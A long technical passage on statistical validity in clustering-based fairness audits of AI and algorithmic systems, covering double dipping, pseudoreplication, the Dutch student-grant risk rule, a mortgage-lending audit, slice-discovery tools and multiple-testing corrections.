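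Leaving out the group attribute does not guarantee independence either. In an example from Bourgon and colleagues, a researcher uses k-means to divide samples from two classes of patients into two clusters, ignoring the classes. The researcher then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters and tests them for differences between the classes. If some genes really do differ strongly between the classes, the clusters will nearly match the classes. Choosing genes that differ between clusters then amounts to choosing genes that differ between classes, including genes that differ only by chance.

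This could happen in an audit if one group writes in a distinctive dialect, because the clusters might then match the groups closely. If an auditor started with thirty types of error, picked those whose frequency varies most between clusters, and then tested them for differences between groups, the auditor would get too many false positives. Step 2 of the argument fails here because group is related to the text. The composition test on a single cluster does not have this problem because it tests for that relation. Its result would be correct, but it might show only that the groups write differently.

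### Choosing the settings after seeing the disparities

Bi and colleagues call the two forms of double dipping described earlier label adaptivity and hypothesis adaptivity. Label adaptivity occurs when the cluster labels come from the data, and hypothesis adaptivity occurs when the data determine what to test, including the number of clusters. The exchangeability argument addresses label adaptivity when the clustering did not use the group attribute, but it does not address hypothesis adaptivity if the analyst looked at the group shares before making that choice.

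Suppose the auditor runs k-means with eight clusters, sees no striking disparity, and tries ten clusters, then a different embedding model, then two new random seeds. On the fifth attempt, a medical cluster that is 68% group A appears. Although the algorithm never used the group labels, the auditor used them to decide when to stop. With one test per attempt at the 5% level and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is smaller in practice because the attempts produce overlapping clusters, but the auditor can't calculate it from the final p-value.

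Published tools also have this flexibility. Ackerman and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms with various settings and distance measures, and tested whether the model did worse in any cluster. They left corrections for multiple tests to future work and described the p-value as an initial sanity check. Such a check is enough for screening when developers will investigate each result, but an audit that accuses a company of discrimination needs stronger evidence.

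An auditor can make any choice that depends only on X and E without needing a selective correction for a composition test. The auditor may read the failures, merge two clusters that look alike, reject an embedding that sorts by response length, or single out the medical cluster as the most dangerous, as long as the group labels stay hidden until these choices are final. A colleague can hold the label column until then. For an error-rate test, the auditor has to make the choices before seeing which prompts led to failures.

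Vohra and Ravikiran were stricter and fixed their primary test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This null result is more convincing because the audit did detect disparities that they planted, in proportion to their size.

According to Bi and colleagues, testing on new data doesn't fully remove hypothesis adaptivity, because the claim may still be one chosen from many candidates. An ordinary test is valid if the auditor commits to one cluster, one group comparison and one set of settings before opening the new data. An auditor who tests twenty promising disparities on the new data and reports only the two that are significant is still selecting.

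### When individual items are not exchangeable

So far each failure has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but many evaluation sets contain several items from the same person. A user with a chronic illness may ask five medical questions and get five bad answers. All five carry the same group label, but shuffling the labels one failure at a time can assign them to different groups, which could never occur in the real data.

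*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes this error of treating related observations as independent. In a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers made it, and another 36% may have but gave too little information to tell. Bioconductor's guide makes the same point about cells. Thousands of cells from ten donors are still only ten independent samples, so the guide adds up the data from each donor's cells before testing.

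The effect can be large. Suppose the 400 failures came from 80 users with five each, and 38 users belong to group A. The medical cluster consists of all the failures of 10 users, 7 of them from A, so 35 of its 50 failures come from A. This is slightly more lopsided than the running example, but Fisher's exact test on the users gives a p-value of about 0.18, whereas the test on individual failures in the running example gave 0.0022.

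The solution is to shuffle the labels in a way that matches how they came about. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) gives the rules for blocks of related observations. If every observation in a block has the same label, as when a block holds one person's failures, the analyst shuffles labels between whole blocks of equal size. A user with five failures can swap labels only with another user who has five, so there may be few possible shuffles. If the labels vary within a block, as they do when an auditor sends the same application under several names, the analyst shuffles them within each block.

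Failures can also be related because of where people live or what they have in common. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulates audits of decisions about people in different parts of a city. An audit generates outcomes from an imaginary "fair world" to find out what chance would produce. Outcomes may cluster in some neighborhoods for legitimate reasons. If the fair world doesn't account for this, an accidental overlap between those neighborhoods and where a group lives will look like discrimination.

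The simulations represented legitimate variation with a surface over a square grid, and finer grids allowed more of it. The audit rejected fair systems 10.4% of the time on a grid with two points per side and 4.4% of the time with three. With six, the rate was 0.6%, but the audit's chance of detecting a disparity of a given size had fallen from 55% to 11%, because such a flexible surface also absorbed part of the real disparity. So a null hypothesis can be too strict or too lenient. Shuffling group labels freely among all the failures tests the strictest null hypothesis, which allows no legitimate connection between group and content.

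### The audit of mortgage lending

*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) illustrates these conditions in a real audit, where the failure of interest was a denied application. Rathod, Chande and Nagda used k-means to group 99,524 mortgage applications from 2023 records for the Chicago area into five clusters, based on income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They then compared denial rates between groups within each cluster.

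Neither race nor the denial outcome was an input to the clustering. The interest rate could easily have leaked the outcome, because lenders report it only for loans they grant. Rathod and colleagues left the rate out because including it would have removed every denied application from the data. If they had filled in the missing rates with an average, every denied application would have had the same rate, and k-means could have used that to separate denials from approvals.

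They also chose the number of clusters without using race or denials, by comparing silhouette scores, which depend only on the four financial features. They considered fewer than four clusters too coarse for the audit and settled on five, which scored 0.42, although two scored best, at 0.59. Ordinary tests of race against denial within each cluster would therefore have needed no correction for the clustering.

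Rathod and colleagues used the four-fifths rule from US discrimination guidelines, which flags a group if its acceptance rate is below 80% of the reference group's. They examined 45 combinations of cluster and group, covering race, ethnicity and sex, and flagged ten, all involving race. They write in the abstract that Black applicants face "significantly higher" denial rates, but they ran no significance tests.

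A few of the comparisons show how much the ratio can hide:

| Cluster | Group | Group size | Denied | White applicants denied | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 34 | 94.1% | 76.8% | 0.25 (flagged) |
| Heavy debt | Black | 2,372 | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0.65 (flagged) |
| Small loan relative to property value | Black | 2,146 | 44.8% | 20.3% | 0.69 (flagged) |
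| Upper-middle income | Black | 1,301 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 0.82 (not flagged) |

The most extreme ratio rests on 34 people, of whom lenders accepted two. Lenders would have accepted about eight at the white acceptance rate. The two-sided p-value for this difference is roughly 0.01, which would not be significant after correcting for 45 comparisons. The gap for Black applicants with small loans relative to property value is around 20 standard errors, far too large for chance or multiple testing to explain. The evidence in the last row is also much stronger than in the first, but the rule does not flag it, because when lenders accept most applicants, even a large gap in denials has little effect on the ratio of acceptances.

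The clustering features alone could still explain the gap in the third row. Rathod and colleagues rule this out because both groups belong to the same financial cluster, but that cluster contains 15,680 applications with a range of incomes and debts, and Black applicants in it may have had more debt than white ones. A regression on the four features, or comparisons between closely matched applicants, would test this directly. Neither could account for credit scores, which the public records omit and which Rathod and colleagues list as a limitation.

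## What happens when the clusters are built from the errors themselves?

Rathod and colleagues kept loan denials out of their clustering. Many tools for finding model failures instead include the errors in the clustering, because developers want to see clusters where the model does badly. An ordinary error-rate test on such clusters is unreliable because the algorithm has already grouped the failures together. The size of the distortion depends on how much weight the algorithm gives the errors.

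### Adding the failure codes to the embedding

Suppose an auditor takes the 2,000 responses from the running example, 400 of which are failures, and adds a column to the embedding that is w for each failure and 0 for each success. The auditor then runs k-means with two clusters. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the rest of the embedding is a single number per response, drawn from a standard normal distribution and unrelated to failure.

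K-means searches for the split that explains the most variance. Splitting the embedding at its median explains 2/π, or about 0.64. Separating failures from successes explains all the variance of the new column, which is w² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16w². Once w passes 2, separating the failures explains more, so the best split puts all 400 failures in one cluster and all 1,600 successes in the other. The clusters then have failure rates of 100% and 0%, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³³, even though the embedding is unrelated to failure.

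Smaller weights also distort the test. Suppose that by chance the upper half of the embedding has a failure rate higher by d. The cluster centres then differ by about 1.6 in the embedding and by w times the difference in failure rates, D, in the new column. Because k-means assigns each item to the nearer centre, a failure can reach the upper cluster with an embedding value lower by w²D/1.6 than a success would need. This moves enough failures upwards to add 0.16w²D to the difference. Solving D = d + 0.16w²D gives D = d/(1 − 0.16w²), so the clustering multiplies whatever difference chance produced:

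| Weight w | Chance difference multiplied by | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 21% |
| 1.9 | 2.37 | 41% |
| Above 2 | Complete separation | 100% |

These figures are for large samples, and collecting more data does not reduce them. The threshold will differ in practice, because real embeddings have many dimensions and auditors usually ask for more than two clusters. An auditor can still easily cross it by accident, for example by rescaling every column to a variance of 1, a common default that gives the failure column a weight of 2.5.

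A composition test can remain valid when the clustering uses the failure codes. In the extreme case, where all the failures are in one cluster, the test compares the two groups' failure rates, 18.8% and 21.2%, and gives a p-value of about 0.2.

### How much real tools rely on errors

A slice is a subset of data that shares some characteristic, and slice discovery is the search for slices where a model does badly. Errors play a fairly small part in *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021). UDIS builds a tree by applying hierarchical clustering to an image classifier's internal features for each test image, without using the errors. Errors affect where UDIS cuts the tree, because it treats the largest branch with 100% accuracy as a single cluster. They also affect which clusters the developer sees, because UDIS discards every cluster whose accuracy is at least two-thirds of the overall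 accuracy and lists the rest from worst to best.

Clusters in UDIS can be as small as five images, so they can easily pass that filter by chance. One classifier that Krishnakumar and colleagues tested was 92% accurate at telling whether a person was smiling, which put the cutoff at about 61%. Two mistakes in a cluster of five are therefore enough to pass. If errors occurred at random, about 5% of five-image clusters would contain at least two, and those clusters would go to the top of the list.

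PlaneSpot, the tool introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), reduces the classifier's features to two dimensions before clustering. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), it also uses the classifier's confidence, which is related to error but not the same, since classifiers tend to make more mistakes when they are unsure. PlaneSpot then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours larger clusters than UDIS's ranking does.

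Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, let the developer set the weight of the errors directly. Domino assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own normal distribution of embeddings (z), its own mix of true labels (y) and its own mix of model predictions (ŷ). The algorithm looks for the slices S that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

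With γ = 0, only the embeddings count. Suppose an item's prediction is twice as common in one slice as in another, and its label is equally common in both. With γ = 1, the prediction favours the first slice by 2 to 1. With γ = 10, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, and the item's embedding would have to match the first slice far worse than the second to outweigh it.

As γ increases, the slices approach the cells of a confusion matrix, the table that sorts items by true label and predicted label. As a baseline, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a method that ignores the embeddings and returns these cells as its slices. This baseline did better than Domino at finding slices that arise when a model relies on a misleading correlation, such as identifying collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Domino did much better on rare subgroups and on subgroups with many wrong labels.

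Testing a Domino slice on new items can leave the circularity in place. Domino's rule for assigning an item uses the input and its true label, which together with the model's prediction reveal whether the model was wrong. If the rule uses this information on the new items, it can sort them by error too. To run an error-rate test, an auditor has to assign the new items by their embeddings alone.

In a post about its bias-detection method, the City of Amsterdam describes adding the model's errors as an extra feature, normalizing all the features, and then giving the error feature a larger scale than the others. The developers tried several scales to avoid clusters whose members had nothing in common except errors. They also compared clustering algorithms and preferred k-means, partly because it found the largest bias in three of four datasets. Choosing an algorithm this way is risky because,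 in data without any bias, it would select the one that exaggerated chance differences most.

In Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, the errors are part of what the algorithm maximizes. It gives each item a weight between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights to make the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ measures how wrong the model was on item i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is among item i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The slice can contain at most a fixed share of the data. The second term rewards slices whose members resemble each other. If λ is 0, the algorithm takes the items with the largest errors.

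Building clusters from the errors works well for debugging. On a benchmark with planted slices, 47% to 61% of the algorithm's top ten items belonged to the right slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. But every test case contains a slice on which the model does badly, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an algorithm would report a problem when there is none.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the items the model got wrong. As in the running example, the auditor cannot test error rates without assigning the successes to clusters too.

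A composition test can also go wrong with CB-SLICE. The tool works on models that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the label. It encourages the members of a cluster to share both the true and the predicted values of these concepts. Konforti and colleagues give "dark skin" as an example of such a concept. If an auditor tested whether people with dark skin were over-represented in a cluster, the test would use the same attribute that helped form the cluster.

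### How hierarchical bias-aware clustering works

*Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users* (Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya, 2021) presents an algorithm, known as HBAC, for recommendation systems, which often serve people with mainstream tastes well and others badly. HBAC searches for the badly served users without predefined groups. Holstege and colleagues adapted it for their audit of the Dutch student-grant rule.

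The algorithm needs a set of features for each person and a bias metric, which is a score for how the model treated that person. In the running example, the metric would be the failure code. The version that Holstege and colleagues printed works from the top down:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the bias metric has the highest standard deviation.
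3. Split that cluster in two with k-means, or with k-modes if the features are categories. (K-modes uses the most common value of each feature as a cluster's centre and counts how many features differ from it.)
4. Keep the split if both new clusters reach a minimum size and at least one has an average bias metric no lower than the original cluster's. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is over.

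Despite the name, bias has little influence on the clusters in this version. Step 3 uses only the features. The bias condition in step 4 has no effect, so only the size condition can reject a split. A cluster's average is a weighted average of the averages of its two parts, so if 30% of its members have a harmful outcome, the rate can't be below 30% in both parts.

In step 2, the algorithm starts with the clusters in which outcomes are most mixed, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no metric with rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at 50%. This order matters if the algorithm stops early, since it will have divided some clusters and not others. But Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds so that splitting would continue until the minimum size prevented it. By then the algorithm has tried every cluster, so the order doesn't affect the result.

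The final clusters therefore depend on the features, the minimum size and any random starting points, but not directly on who had a harmful outcome. This is an inference from the printed steps, and software with a different acceptance rule could behave differently. For a given minimum size, the clusters would then meet the condition described earlier for testing error rates without correcting for the clustering.

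The harmful outcomes did influence the clustering in the Dutch audit, through the choice of minimum cluster size. Holstege and colleagues tried four sizes and chose the one with the highest Calinski-Harabasz index, a ratio of the variance between clusters to the variance within them. They wanted the bias metric to vary little within clusters and a lot between them. This choice is a mild form of double dipping, which they dealt with by testing on held-out data.

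Users of the software should also check the direction of the coding, which is the reverse of the paper's. In the paper, a higher score means worse treatment. Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organization that took part in the audit, publishes the open-source version as *unsupervised bias detection*. According to its documentation, users should code harmful outcomes as 0 and others as 1. An auditor who mistakenly uses the paper's convention in the software will see the best-treated cluster reported as the worst.

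### A simulation without any bias

Holstege and colleagues tested HBAC on simulated data with 1,000 people, two features and five true clusters. They drew each cluster's centre at random between −1 and 1 and added normal noise to the features. In one version, everyone's bias score came from the same normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there was no bias to find. In the other version, the average score rose in equal steps from −1 in the first cluster to 1 in the last.

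Over 1,000 runs of each version, HBAC showed substantial differences on the data used for clustering, even when there was no bias. Those differences disappeared on data held out beforehand. When there was real bias, it still showed up in the held-out data, though slightly less often.

Holstege and colleagues attribute the false differences to clusters "selected to maximize the difference in the bias metric". But if the printed steps form clusters from features alone, there must be another cause, most likely the choice of which cluster to report. If bias scores are unrelated to the features, a cluster picked at random would differ from the rest by 0 on average, even on the original data. With five clusters of 200 people each, however, the highest-scoring cluster's average would exceed everyone else's by about 0.10, while the standard error for a cluster chosen in advance is only 0.08.

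This explanation is inferred from the pseudocode, and Holstege and colleagues do not report it as a result. It would be easy to check by repeating the simulation and reporting a random cluster each time. If the false difference vanished, the search for the worst cluster would be the whole cause, and an auditor could correct for that search without setting any data aside. If some of the difference remained, the clustering itself would be using the bias scores.

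Even with new data, when Holstege and colleagues tested all the clusters, they found at least one false difference far more than 5% of the time unless they applied a Bonferroni correction. This correction makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. They also note that their simulated data were simple, and that HBAC might behave differently with many features and few people.

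### The Dutch student-grant rule

The grants were for students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed to have moved out when they had not, and the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk score to decide whose address to check. The formula was

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ was 1.2 or 1.1 for the two levels of vocational education, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ ranged from 5 to 120 points and was higher for younger students and for those who lived closer to their parents. R₃ added at most 30 points, depending on the student's current age and their age when they registered at the new address. DUO classed students who scored 60 or more as high risk and concentrated its investigations on them.

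For example, a student aged 21 or 22 who lived between 2 and 5 km from their parents received 65 points for R₂. With no points from R₃, the score was 78 at the lowest vocational level and 52 at university. Only the vocational student was high risk, although both students were in the same age and distance bands.

DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way. In 2024, the Dutch education minister apologized for indirect discrimination, which in European law means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The government announced €61 million in compensation.

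Holstege and colleagues used the high-risk label as their bias metric. The label shows which students the rule singled out but not whether they were cheating, so it doesn't measure error. To measure error, they would have needed to know who had received a grant improperly, and DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the students in their data.

The 2014 data covered 248,649 students. Holstege and colleagues left out 34,050 with an unknown risk, often because the distance to their parents was missing. They used 80% of the remaining 214,599 to form clusters and kept 20% for testing. HBAC found three clusters, and each student in the test data went to the cluster with the nearest centre. The results on the test data were as follows:

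| Cluster | Students | High risk inside | High risk outside | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,356 | 3.39% | 25.58% | −22.19 points | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 | 24,650 | 18.88% | 20.83% | −1.95 points | 1.73 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 6,914 | 49.46% | 13.99% | 35.47 points | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |

All three differences are significant, including the small one for cluster 2. Cluster 1 consisted entirely of university students, most of whom lived far from their parents. Cluster 3 had more vocational students living close to home.

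By 2019, new students in higher professional education and at university could no longer get the grant, so the population was smaller and mostly vocational. After similar exclusions, Holstege and colleagues had 38,976 students and found two clusters. In the test data, 17.29% of the 2,065 students in one cluster were high risk, against 46.34% of those outside it. The paper gives the difference as −22.19 points, but the rates differ by 29.05 points. The printed figure matches the one for cluster 1 in 2014, so it is probably a copying error. Either difference would be highly significant in a sample of this size, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

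### What the clusters had to do with migration background

Holstege and colleagues had no data on individual students' origins. But Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could provide the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. There were 160 combinations, and everyone with the same combination belonged to the same cluster, so a weighted average gave an estimate for each cluster:

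| Year and cluster | High risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, cluster 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2014, cluster 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 2014, cluster 3 | 50% | 41% |
| 2019, cluster 1 | 17% | 14% |
| 2019, cluster 2 | 46% | 36% |

In both years, the clusters with more high-risk students also had more students with a non-European migration background, but the match was far from exact. In 2014, most students in the worst-treated cluster did not have this background, and about 65% of the students who did were in the other two clusters.

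These shares also give a rough estimate of the disparity between the groups. If the rule had treated everyone within a cluster alike, about 27% of students with a non-European migration background would have been high risk in 2014, compared with 18% of other students. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because the combinations within a cluster had different scores. An auditor who knew the share of each group in every combination could calculate the gap much more precisely without clustering.

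### A difference that was bound to appear

The very small p-values are less impressive than they look. HBAC clustered students by education, age and distance, and the high-risk label was calculated from the same three characteristics, apart from the small adjustment in R₃. The scoring table alone shows that there would be large differences:

- Every student outside university who lived within 2 km of their parents scored at least 60 and was high risk.
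- No student who lived more than 20 km from their parents could reach 60, whatever their age or education.

Clusters that differed in distance would almost certainly also differ in their high-risk rates. Testing this on new students confirms that the agency applied the same rule to them. It does not add evidence that the rule was biased, and neither splitting the data nor correcting for multiple tests changes that.

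The audit's useful findings were the size of the differences and their connection to migration background. The clusters showed which combinations of characteristics the rule penalized most, and the national statistics showed who tended to have them. Neither finding depends on a p-value, since the data covered nearly all the students the rule scored in those years.

### Predictions and accuracy need different null hypotheses

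The same problem can arise with a trained model, even when the features don't help predict the outcome. Holstege and colleagues simulated outcomes that were 0 or 1 with equal probability in every cluster. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict them from the two features. A t-test on new data still often showed significant differences between clusters in the predicted values.

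Suppose noise in the training data leads the model to predict a probability of 0.5 + 0.01x, where x is a feature with a standard normal distribution. If an auditor splits 200 people at the median of x, the average predictions in the two halves are about 0.508 and 0.492. The difference is small, but so is the variation within each half. The predictions are just x on another scale, and rescaling does not change a t statistic. It is therefore about 18.7, the same as for the median split described earlier.

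New data cannot help here, because the model does give higher predictions to people with higher values of x. The null hypothesis of equal average predictions is false, and a test with enough data will reject it. To find out whether the predictions differ more than those of a model trained on noise would, an auditor needs a different null hypothesis.

For this, Holstege and colleagues suggest a permutation test that shuffles the true outcomes among the people. The auditor has to retrain the model after each shuffle, or the shuffling won't affect the predictions. Each retrained model picks up some noise of its own, so small differences like that between 0.508 and 0.492 no longer stand out. In the simulation, this test did not produce the false differences that the t-test did.

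Accuracy behaves differently because it depends on the true outcomes as well as the predictions. If an outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, any prediction is right half the time, in every cluster. The ordinary null hypothesis of equal accuracy is then true, and Holstege and colleagues found that the permutation test had a false positive rate of about 5%, as it should.

Equal accuracy is still not a suitable null hypothesis for every audit. In another version of the simulation, the probability that the outcome was 1 rose from 0.1 in the first cluster to 0.9 in the last. Even a model that knew these probabilities could be right at most 50% of the time in the middle cluster and 90% in the first and last. A significant difference in accuracy would show that some people's outcomes are harder to predict, which could happen without any fault in the model.

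Holstege and colleagues leave the choice to the auditor, who may not care about differences that would appear even if the features were unrelated to the outcome. But for a system like DUO's, those differences could be the most objectionable. If living near one's parents did not predict improper use of the grant, the rule sent investigators to certain students for no good reason. A permutation test that treated the resulting disparity as background would not flag it.

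The permutation test would not have worked for DUO's rule, which was a fixed table of points. There was no model to retrain, so shuffling the outcomes would have left every risk score unchanged. An auditor would also have had difficulty testing the rule's accuracy, because DUO mostly investigated students whom the rule had classed as high risk. Its records therefore contain much less information about how many of the other students had received the grant improperly.

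## How much does picking the worst of many clusters add?

In the simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the highest-scoring cluster looked worse than the rest even when there was no bias. The same can happen in any audit that forms several clusters and reports the worst one. It can happen even if the clustering ignored the errors, because the auditor then uses the errors to choose the cluster.

### Twenty clusters with the same failure rate

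Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 prompts by topic into 20 clusters of 50, and the model has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt. Each cluster will have about five failures, give or take two. The worst cluster will usually have nine or ten, and its failure rate will average 18.5%. If the auditor collected 50 new prompts on the same topic, the model would fail on about 10% of them. This is the winner's curse: the most extreme of several estimates tends to overstate its true value. It gets worse with more clusters and better with larger ones:

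| Number of clusters | Prompts in each | True failure rate | Average rate in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 50 | 10% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 20 | 500 | 10% | 13% |

Testing more clusters also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 100 tests it is above 99% (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). The chance is lower for clusters of 50 because failures come in whole numbers. Nine failures give a one-sided p-value of 0.058 and ten give 0.025, so a cluster needs ten to be significant. At least one of the 20 clusters reaches ten in about 39% of audits.

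Correcting the p-values leaves the estimated failure rates unchanged. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that estimated effects that remain significant after a correction still tend to be too large. Suppose the true failure rate in one of the 20 clusters is 20%. Under the strictest common correction, its p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes 13 failures out of 50, or 26%. The auditor will either miss the cluster (about four times out of five) or overstate its failure rate by at least six percentage points.

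The review recommends measuring the effect again on new data or using shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the clusters differ beyond what chance would produce. If all 20 clusters have the same true rate, their observed rates will typically vary by about four points, and a good shrinkage method would pull the worst cluster most of the way back to 10%.

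### The running example, corrected for eight clusters

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, regardless of how the tests are related.

If the auditor picked the medical cluster because it was the most lopsided of the eight, its p-value of 0.0022 becomes 8 × 0.0022, or about 0.018. That is still significant at the 0.05 level.

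But eight may not be the right number. The medical cluster remains significant for up to 22 tests, and an audit can easily exceed that:

| What the auditor looked at | Tests | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute in eight clusters | 8 | 0.018 |
| Two attributes in eight clusters | 16 | 0.035 |
| Three attributes in eight clusters | 24 | 0.053 |
| One attribute and five clustering settings with eight clusters each | 40 | 0.088 |

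The number of metrics also matters. An auditor who compares groups on refusals, factual errors and rudeness has three times as many chances to find a disparity as one who compares them only on refusals.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, define the "universe" as every hypothesis that the procedure could have selected, including those it would have selected if the data had been different. An auditor who stopped after five clustering settings because the fifth gave a striking result might otherwise have tried ten, so the universe may include hypotheses from settings that were never run. Without a written stopping rule, the size of the universe is unknown.

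Bonferroni can be too strict for overlapping tests, such as those from five clusterings of the same failures. An auditor who fixed the five settings in advance can instead shuffle the group labels many times and record the smallest p-value across all 40 clusters after each shuffle. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which that minimum is 0.0022 or less. It will be close to 0.018 if the five clusterings are almost identical, and closer to 0.088 if they are very different.

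Combining attributes increases the number of subgroups fastest. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) considers an audit with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. Even if the model treated all of them alike, testing each at the 0.05 level would flag about 130. Many subgroups would also contain too few people for a useful test.

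A correction for the number of tests cannot fix a badly chosen null hypothesis. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) criticizes audits that flag a subgroup whenever its disparity exceeds that of each of its attributes alone. If a model fails women 5 points more often and rural users 5 points more often, it may fail rural women 10 points more often even if the combination has no effect of its own. In synthetic data, this kind of rule flagged an average of 66.1 false subgroups per dataset. A method that first added up the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 and still found 84% of the combinations that did have an effect of their own.

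### Allowing some false positives

Bonferroni can miss real disparities when there are many tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings (counted as zero if there are none). At a rate of 5%, an auditor who reports 20 disparities in each audit should expect at most about one false positive per audit.

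The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports it along with everything above it. To see the difference, suppose the other seven clusters in the running example have these numbers of failures from group A:

| Cluster | Failures from A, out of 50 | p-value | Bonferroni-corrected | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
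|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 34 | 0.0022 | 0.018 | 0.00625 |
| Programming | 15 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.0125 |
| Cooking | 32 | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.01875 |
| Each of the other five | 21 or 22 | Above 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 or higher |

Only the medical cluster remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, while programming and cooking also remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee is weaker because it only limits the expected proportion of false findings across the whole list. If one disparity in a list of 20 is false, a newspaper that picks three of them may include the false one.

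*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the standard procedure requires tests that are independent or positively related. Composition tests on separate clusters are slightly negatively related, because each failure from A can land in only one cluster. With eight clusters, this should make little difference. A stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, works for any relationship between the tests. Here it would report only the medical cluster, with a corrected p-value of about 0.048.

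Unlike both of these procedures, α-investing can be used when the number of tests isn't known in advance. The auditor starts with a budget of, say, 0.05 and decides how much to risk on each test. A non-significant result uses up roughly the amount risked, and a significant result adds to the budget. This controls a slightly different quantity, the expected number of false positives divided by the expected number of significant results.

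The order of the tests now matters. Suppose the auditor risks 0.02 on each cluster and gains 0.05 for each finding. If the medical, programming and cooking clusters come first, all three are significant, and plenty of the budget is left for the other five. If those five come first, the first two use up almost the whole budget, leaving too little to risk 0.02 on a third, and the auditor never reaches the medical cluster. The auditor has to choose the order without looking at the p-values, for example by how much harm a failure in each topic could do.

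### How tools that search for failures handle multiplicity

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, a tool that looks for slices defined by feature values, such as people with doctorates, where a model has a higher loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) than on the rest of the data. Slice Finder uses α-investing when it tests these slices. Chung and colleagues note that even eight tests have a 34% chance of at least one false positive, and that a search may cover thousands of slices.

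Slice Finder tests slices with fewer conditions first, and larger slices before smaller ones, because it assumes most real problems will turn up early. It risks its entire budget on each test. Taken literally, this means the search ends at the first test that finds nothing.

Chung and colleagues compared the three corrections on census data with 30,000 people, at significance levels up to 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg and α-investing found more of the real problems than Bonferroni but also made more false discoveries, and α-investing was slightly more accurate overall. (The paper's wording is confused here, since they compare Benjamini-Hochberg with itself and describe Bonferroni as both conservative and prone to false discoveries.) They think the main advantage of α-investing is that a user can keep exploring without fixing the number of tests in advance.

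However, Slice Finder's algorithm appears to undercount its tests. It tests a slice only if the difference in loss is large enough, and in several experiments the minimum was 0.4 standard deviations. If losses vary equally inside and outside the slice, a slice of 25 people that just meets this minimum has a t statistic of about 0.4 × √25 = 2, which is significant at the 0.05 level, as is any larger slice that passes the filter. The filter has therefore already selected slices for large differences before α-investing counts any tests, and the slices it rejected are never counted.

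Chung and colleagues also tried k-means as a baseline. Its clusters had an average effect size of around zero, so grouping similar people did not locate the model's problems. This matters less to an auditor who wants valid tests, because clusters formed without using the model's errors need correction only for the number of clusters.

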